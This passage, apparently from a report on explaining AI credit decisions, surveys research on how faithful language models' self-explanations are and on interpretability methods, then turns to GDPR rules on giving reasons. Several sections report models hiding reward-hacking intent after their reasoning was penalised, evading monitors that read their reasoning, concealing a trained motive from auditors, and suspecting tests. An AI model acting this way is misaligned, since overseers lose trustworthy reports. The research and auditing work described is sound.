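Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 15% for the smallest Qwen model and around 7% for the leading commercial models.

One of their examples is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it kills two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that the numbers were equal and that a car should not actively steer into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both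 models chose to swerve, even though the principle they had stated does not depend on sex and still required the car to continue.

Another example is closer to lending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict whether a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, according to census data from 1994. It answered yes, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. When the woman was black and divorced, with the same job, education and hours, it answered no. The explanation had discussed the pay gap between men and women, but not race or marital status. (Since both facts changed at once, the pair does not show which one mattered.)

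Each model decided each case only once, so a bank that found such a pair should repeat both cases before drawing conclusions. The examples are also not typical. On the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how a model uses the most relevant facts, not from hiding social bias.

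The average score also varied by subject. It was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the car dilemmas, where several of the smaller models' explanations left observers worse off than no explanation. A bank should therefore measure the score on its own applications. Even a high score is an average, so some explanations can still mislead. Nobody has shown that 7% of explanations are highly misleading in lending too, but if they were, about 70 of every 1,000 refusal letters would give applicants the wrong idea of what to change.

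### Whether the model has information that outsiders lack

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a language model can report on its own decisions at all. They think it produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. If they are right, an outsider who saw only the case and the answer should be able to write an equally good explanation.

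Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, then measuring the score again. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in a sales department would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude pointed to low pay for someone of her age and education. For a second employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly from each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when given the swapped explanations.

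On average the difference was much smaller. Self-explanations beat the substitutes in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so an outsider's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but any competent model would have guessed most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation.

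A cleaner test would use decisions that nobody could guess. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built one by extending the earlier comparison of stated and actual weights in language models. They made up 100 characters and gave each one random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. They then trained a model to choose between pairs of products as each character would. The training examples contained only the choices, not the preferences. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight each character gave to each of five attributes.

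The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, the weights calculated from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true preferences, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those calculated from its choices. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The preferences were random, so the model could not have improved by using common sense to guess them. In the main comparison of Qwen models, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of recovering accurate reports as training continued. Two smaller ones chose well but ended up with reports that tended to run opposite to their choices.

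Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones, which are produced by the process they describe. An officer who always blames past defaults will be right about most refusals at a strict bank, even without thinking back to the file. The researchers therefore compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on some of the same stored information as the choices. The experiment shows that a language model can report on its own decisions, but it covered only simple preferences that the researchers had put into the models, so it does not show that models usually do this.

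A model can also explain a decision by showing what would change it, and this kind of explanation can be tested. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a decision about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible to change its own decision. The researchers gave the edited text back to the same model and checked whether its answer changed. The bank could likewise ask its model to edit an applicant's letter just enough that the model would approve her, and then submit the new letter to see whether it does.

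Larger models were much better at this, with the share of edits that worked rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Asking a model to state the key reasons before it made the edit led to edits that were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but those edits changed the model's answer less often. Anyone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

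### Reports of strain and confidence

Language models also describe their own state, with remarks such as "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around a situation changes. Four leading models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing their internal caches and returning them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

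After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points, but it did not fall after the model used a tool that only reported the system's status. The first tool's description was enough to produce the effect, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Two of the models still gave lower ratings after using the tool, and Claude stopped using it.

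Szeider suggests that the models may have written what fitted the story, or that the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can really reduce a patient's pain. In either case, the ratings could not be used to judge how the task was going.

This doesn't contradict the results on prediction, because a rating of strain is not a reason for a decision. It matters to a bank that wants to use the model's stated confidence to choose which applications a person should check. That could work, because in Mayne and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 17 points when it gave its confidence as high, 9 when medium and 3 when low. But the bank should first try Szeider's check, inserting an irrelevant message such as "calibration complete" to see whether the stated confidence goes up.

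### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its decision

If models do not reliably name the causes of their decisions, developers can try training them to do so. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, was being helpful or trying to take credit. Suppose the model answers "helpful", but changes its answer to "take credit" when the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The model's explanation should then mention the secrecy, but it should leave the word out if inserting it made no difference to the answer.

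During training, the model earned a reward for mentioning an inserted word that changed its answer and for leaving out one that did not. This closes the loophole in the hint tests, because a model that mentions every inserted word earns no reward when the word did not matter. The researchers then calculated the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For example, if the inserted words change 50 of 100 answers, and the model mentions them in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6.

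Before training, the two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, had correlations near zero. Training raised these to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. The researchers looked for cheating, such as copying out the whole question to be sure of including the word, and found none. But the improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of insertion. A model that had learned to report the effect of stray words did not reliably report the effect of a user's stated opinion. A bank that trained its model to report the influence of a default therefore could not assume that it would do the same for an accent.

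Cheah and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of training, in which the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became good at this, with a correlation of more than 0.66. Yet the same models still seldom mentioned the words they could correctly identify as having changed their decisions when the researchers asked them to explain those decisions. So a bank may learn more from a direct question ("Did the default change your decision?") than from an open one ("Why did you refuse her?"), at least if someone has trained the model to answer it.

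### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a self-explanation given after the decision, this reasoning becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can help cause the decision. If a model writes "default in March, so the risk is high" and then refuses the loan, that line may have contributed to the refusal.

An experiment can test whether it did. According to Cheah and colleagues, earlier researchers removed parts of the written reasoning or inserted mistakes, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. The bank could change the line to "no default on file". If the model still refuses, that line probably did not cause the refusal. If it now approves, the decision depends on the text, but the text may still be incomplete. For example, the applicant's surname could have led the model to look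 for a default in the first place.

Written reasoning can also be less useful to a reader than an explanation meant for users. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen models and found that observers predicted better from the explanations. The written reasoning averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, and nobody had asked the models to pick out the important facts in it.

Developers value a model's written reasoning mainly for catching misbehaviour. A model rewarded in training for completing tasks may find a way to earn the reward without doing the work, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that stated such plans openly, with phrases like "Let's hack", so that a second model could read the reasoning and flag it. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing such things,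 most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. The company advised other developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

The same thing could happen at a well-meaning bank. Suppose a compliance team reads its model's reasoning, finds remarks about applicants' accents, and has the developer train the model until the remarks disappear. The team can't tell from the cleaner text whether accents still affect the decisions. It should leave the reasoning alone, change the training so that decisions no longer depend on accents, and test those decisions with pairs of applications.

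A model can probably hide more of its reasoning when it needs to write less of it down. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi about Google's October 2026 safety report on a new language model, notes that the model can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A loan decision is not hard in this sense, because a model can make it in a single step without writing anything. Written reasoning that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weaker evidence for a loan decision than for a long piece of programming.

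### How far the comparison with human confabulation holds

Nisbett and Wilson argued that an outsider could explain a decision as well as the person who made it. This view fits language models better than people. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, people were clearly better than outside observers at describing their own choices. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, the explanations kept most of their benefit.

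Another similarity is that false explanations sound as good as true ones, as they did in the card-trick experiment with faces. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports something similar for language models on two technical jobs, making compiled programs run better and choosing the settings for training a model. In one, the models' actions succeeded much more often than the models correctly explained why they worked. In the other, the models diagnosed the problem correctly much more often than they fixed it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both. The models were explaining how software behaves, not their own decisions, but a listener who relies on coherence would have the same trouble telling true explanations from false ones in either case.

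The comparison with human confabulation is weaker on sincerity, because people who confabulate believe what they say, and nobody has established that a language model believes its explanations. It is therefore safer to call a false explanation unfaithful and leave open whether it is also insincere. This matters in practice because training can teach a model to leave things out, as OpenAI found when it penalised written reasoning, and to a reader the result looks the same as an honest mistake.

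The biggest difference is that a bank cannot repeat a loan officer's decision about one applicant, but it can run a language model on her application many times, with and without the default, starting a new conversation each time. If nearly all the refusals disappear when the default is removed, the stated reason was a real one. The bank still can't be sure it was the only reason, because it has tested only the fact that the model named. To look for causes that nobody has thought to name, it would have to examine the model's computation.

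## Tracing the computation inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, based on the calculations inside it. A bank that runs its own network can read every number in it, so it already has the raw material. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input and record its activations.
2. Break the activations into internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name.
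3. Work out which features influenced which others on the way to one output, and draw the result as a graph.
4. Change a feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the toy model, the last step tests whether the program uses a number it computes. Suppose an engineer who has never seen the formula finds an internal number that is 1 for applicants with both a steady income and a long-standing address, and 0 for everyone else. She suspects that the program uses it to add 20 points. She predicts that if she reruns the refused application with the number forced to 0, the score will fall from 50 to 30. If the score stays at 50, the program may compute the number, but it doesn't use it here.

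In a neural network, she would struggle even to find such a number, because nobody has labelled the activations and a single one may stand for several things.

### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Researchers usually call the units of a network neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes the computation harder to trace. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A famous example, in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

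The leading explanation has been *superposition*. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can store each concept as a combination of several neurons' activity. Suppose a bank's language model reads applicants' letters and has only two neurons to record three reasons for a missed payment:

| Reason in the letter | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 1 | 0 |
| Divorce | −0.5 | 0.87 |
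| Flood | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer calculates a score for each reason by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that reason's row, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A letter about illness scores 1 for illness and 0 for the other two reasons, so two neurons are enough to distinguish three concepts.

If the letter mentions both illness and divorce, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each reason registers at only half strength. If it mentions all three reasons, the activations cancel out and none of them registers. Superposition therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

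The network can still function this way, but an engineer who studies only neuron A will see it respond to illness, divorce and floods, and cannot tell what it represents.

### Separating the concepts again

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations from one layer, describes them as a combination of features, and rebuilds them from that description:

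f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = V f + c

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the rebuilt list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b, V and c are parameters. There are usually many more features than neurons. In a common version, training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Together, they require the autoencoder to describe the activations accurately with as few features as possible.

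The penalty matters because many descriptions can be equally accurate. In the example with three reasons, "illness 1, divorce 1, flood 0" and "illness 2, divorce 2, flood 1" both give activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which leaves out a flood the letter never mentioned.

A person or a language model still has to name each feature, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a label such as "illness". The label is a guess about what those passages have in common.

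Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how this approach succeeded early on but disappointed researchers in 2024 and 2025. Teams that analysed the same model found different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to the label. When researchers tried to use features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked just as well. Some researchers responded by changing the network itself, as with the weight-sparse models, which have few connections to trace, while others went back to studying neurons.

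### Evidence that neurons are cleaner than they looked

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to propose superposition. He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

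Cammarata thinks most neurons with a puzzling mixture of meanings acquired their meanings by association. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the mixture random.

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative side, since a neuron may mean one thing above zero and another below it. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random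 sample of 500 neurons.

These percentages depend on what counts as one meaning, and thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay was interesting but defined a single meaning too loosely. He has a point, because a broad enough description can make almost any list of things sound like one thing. A better test is whether the description predicts how the neuron will respond to new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are predictable as well as easy to describe briefly.

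In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying what a neuron adds to the network's output once it is active. Most earlier work had studied what makes a neuron active. One neuron in a Llama model became active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote one of the Gospels. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

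Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

If these results hold up, a bank may be able to read its network directly, without training an autoencoder that only approximates it. The bank would then have a list of what each part responds to or promotes. To explain why it refused an application, it would still have to find out how the parts worked together in that case.

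### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attempt to trace such a chain is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

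To find out, the team built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million internal features. They reused the original network's attention pattern for this sentence, which determines how information moves between words, and added correction terms for what the features failed to reproduce. Then they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer, removed the weak links, and grouped features with related meanings. The result is called an attribution graph.

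The graph contained the two steps. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these and the "Texas" features activated features for saying "Austin". But the graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

All this described the stand-in, so the team went back to the real model and changed its activations:

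| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The push to name a capital weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress the push to name a capital | The model continued with something that was not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

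For the last test, the researchers found the California features by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This test gave the most convincing result, because random damage to a network might stop it from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of California. The researchers also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

The tests are less informative about how much the Texas step normally contributes. The researchers suppressed a feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its original value, which may have a larger effect than switching it off. The model also had a shortcut running in parallel, so it might sometimes have reached "Austin" without the Texas step.

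Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. At that rate, a bank that traced 100 refusals would learn something useful about 25 of them, or perhaps fewer, since refusals may well be harder to trace than answers about state capitals.

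The Dallas result seems solid. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran 100 similar questions on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Half of the questions had a country as the middle step instead of a state. They found features for the middle step in 97 of the questions. Suppressing those features made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even for questions the model had got wrong.

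Patel and colleagues also had a language model group and label the features, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. This cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. On arithmetic questions, though, the labels were too coarse to show how the model under study did the sum.

Graphs can also reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues saw the model work backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. In the written reasoning, this looked like a calculation. A bank's model could do the same if it chose a refusal first and then worked out a debt ratio to match.

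### Turning activations into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes training. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a method that produces sentences instead. It uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second receives an activation from the first, meaning the whole list of numbers at one point in the text, and writes a description of it. The third receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

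Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the second and third copies together to minimise

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. They report the result as

1 − L / (average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation)

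A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

The formula doesn't require the description to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the third copy relies on what the words mean.

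Another experiment tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a note in its instructions saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model became much more likely to give an odd number.

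This is good evidence, because the edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. A bank should also worry about this situation, where a manager's note changes a decision and the model's stated reasons leave out the note. But when the team edited a description to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked only about half the time.

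The method has helped trace at least one real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The team suspected faulty training examples and later found some with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

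### An auditing test and some invented details

Anthropic also tested whether the method could help an AI auditor uncover a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. As a result, the model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and it had learned to conceal the reason for them.

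Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. It could not see the data that had created the motive in either case. The improvement is large, but most attempts still failed. The method did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits. When the auditor could search the text from the model's initial training, an ordinary search worked well and the new method added nothing. A bank that has its developer's training data should therefore search it first.

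The descriptions also contain false statements. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a poem that did not contain them. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such statements remained common throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

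Anyone can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the original text. But if a description of the bank's model mentions distrust of the applicant's accent, there is no text to check it against. The researchers' rules of thumb come from statements about the text, so they may not work as well for statements about what the model is doing. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

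The descriptions can also suggest when a model suspects it is being tested, which matters to anyone who tests one with made-up applications. In a trial of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, they suggested this suspicion in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote it. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making tests more realistic, which tended to lower it. They do not consider it a precise estimate, but it is a reason to make test applications look as real as possible.

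### A chip that engineers already understood

Some critics doubt that testing individual parts can ever lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of brain science to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand completely. They simulated it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor, and they removed them one at a time to see what stopped working.

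Some removals stopped only one of the games. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and that game happened to depend on the one removed. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that it contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

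An engineer can easily make the same mistake with a bank's network. If she suppresses a feature and the refusal disappears, she may call it the "default feature", although it might do something more general, such as reading dates, which the network needs to determine how recent the default was.

The Dallas experiment partly addresses this problem because it replaced one state with another, rather than just breaking something, and the model then gave the right new capital. An equivalent test for the bank would replace the activity for "past default" with the activity for "default repaid in full", taken from another application, and check that the decision changes as it does for people who really have repaid. Such a swap rules out many wrong labels, but only for the part of the computation already found.

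### Whether the stand-in matches the network

Sparse autoencoders and the features in attribution graphs approximate the network, so explanations based on them can be wrong, much as Rudin described for models that imitate other models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changes which features are active. In their main example, a sentence about growing a dangerous microbe activated features for "pathogen". After a small change of wording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on those labels would have let the request through.

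Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 had the lowest scores. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced its score to 0.37 on average across layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13, with only about five of the 20 features staying on the list. For Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.78 and 0.54. These scores are for the most disruptive rewordings the researchers found, not typical ones.

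Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing just one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, and a faithful description should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification to prove a limit on how far the autoencoder can depart from the network for every input in a defined range. With special training, they reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. But they still could not guarantee that more than two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain active after rewording, and their method cannot yet handle a whole language model at once.

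Tests of circuits like those found in the weight-sparse models have a different problem. Researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network with average values or signals from another input, then check whether the answers stay the same. But the circuit's parts then receive signals they would not normally get, so a circuit may pass the test because it handles unusual signals well.

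In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automated methods, checking which circuit in each pair agreed better with the full model's answers to new questions. On four tasks, the standard score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method that found them. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 cases selected by the researchers. A better search program would not solve this problem, because it would still use the faulty score to choose circuits.

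The bank therefore needs more than a high score for a circuit. Someone should also use the circuit to predict decisions on new applications and compare it with other circuits of the same size.

### Full understanding or tools for set tasks

Researchers disagree about what this work should aim for. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, from a pragmatic one, which develops tools for particular safety tasks. They list incompleteness and scale among the open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. They also warn that larger models develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace.

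The problem of scale grows with the number of steps in a decision, because an attribution graph covers only one fragment of output. If a bank's model writes 1,000 fragments of reasoning before it refuses a loan, a full trace would need 1,000 graphs. Labelling them by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A language model could label them for $50 to $600 at the prices Patel and colleagues report, but someone would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

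Cammarata is optimistic about understanding a whole network. He suggests this may be easier than understanding one part, since each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis and regards this part as highly speculative.

Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times article explains his worry that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when a neuron for socks is also active. Labeling every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons, as it does with the input factors of a loan model.

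The right aim depends on the claim someone needs to support. To show that a past default contributed to a refusal, the bank need only find and test one path from the default to the decision. To show that an applicant's ethnic origin had no influence, it would have to account for every path, which present methods cannot do. Comparing equally risky applicants from different groups provides better evidence for that claim.

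### Explaining one refusal

Looking inside a network that scores a few dozen facts from a form adds little, because the bank can change each fact and run the network again. It could even test every pair of facts quickly.

The methods are more useful when a language model has read a long letter, because there are too many words and implications to change one by one. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and gives her past default as the reason. The bank could proceed as follows:

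1. *Get access to the activations.* The bank needs to run the model itself or ask the developer to do the analysis. A company that can only send text to somebody else's model cannot use these methods.
2. *Look for causes that the model did not name.* The bank traces the word "refuse" and reads descriptions of the activations at several points in the letter. Suppose features for the default appear, as expected, but so do features for the town where the applicant grew up.
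3. *Change the features.* If suppressing the features for the town makes a refusal less likely, and suppressing unrelated features equally strongly does not, the town is a serious suspect.
4. *Change the letter.* The bank replaces the town with another of similar size and runs each version 20 times.

If the model refuses 19 times with the original town and 6 times with the other, the bank has found a cause that neither the applicant nor the model mentioned, and should not send the refusal. It should also test more towns and more applicants, in case the model is using birthplace as a stand-in for ethnic origin. If the model refuses 19 times with either town, the features may have been mislabeled, or the model may have registered the town without using it for the decision. Either way, the bank should leave the town out of its explanation.

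Once the bank knows what to test, it needs only the last step to work out what it has to tell the applicant. An auditor should also get the graph, the descriptions and the results of every test, including the ones that found nothing.

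## Meeting a legal duty to give reasons

A bank that knows why its system refused an applicant must still decide how much to tell her, and in many places the law sets a minimum. In the European Union, that minimum depends on how much the machine contributed to the decision. In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

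### What the GDPR promises

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automated decisions in three places that matter here:

- *Article 22* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.
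- *Article 15(1)(h)* lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- *Recital 71*, a paragraph in the law's introduction, says that she should also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision.

Of the three, only the recital mentions an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR promised people only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Under the first view, the bank could tell the applicant that it adds up points for income, address and repayment record, while under the second it would have to tell her about the default.

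### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay.

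OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court hearing the case saw that this argument would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

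No one has set a numerical threshold for "strongly". Suppose a bank's officers see a score before they decide. If they overrule only 2 of every 1,000 refusals it recommends, the bank would struggle to show that they make the decisions, but if they overrule 300, it has a good case. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, but a bank that scores its own applicants should also expect to be asked whether officers who follow every recommendation are really making the decisions.

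### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU considered the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good.

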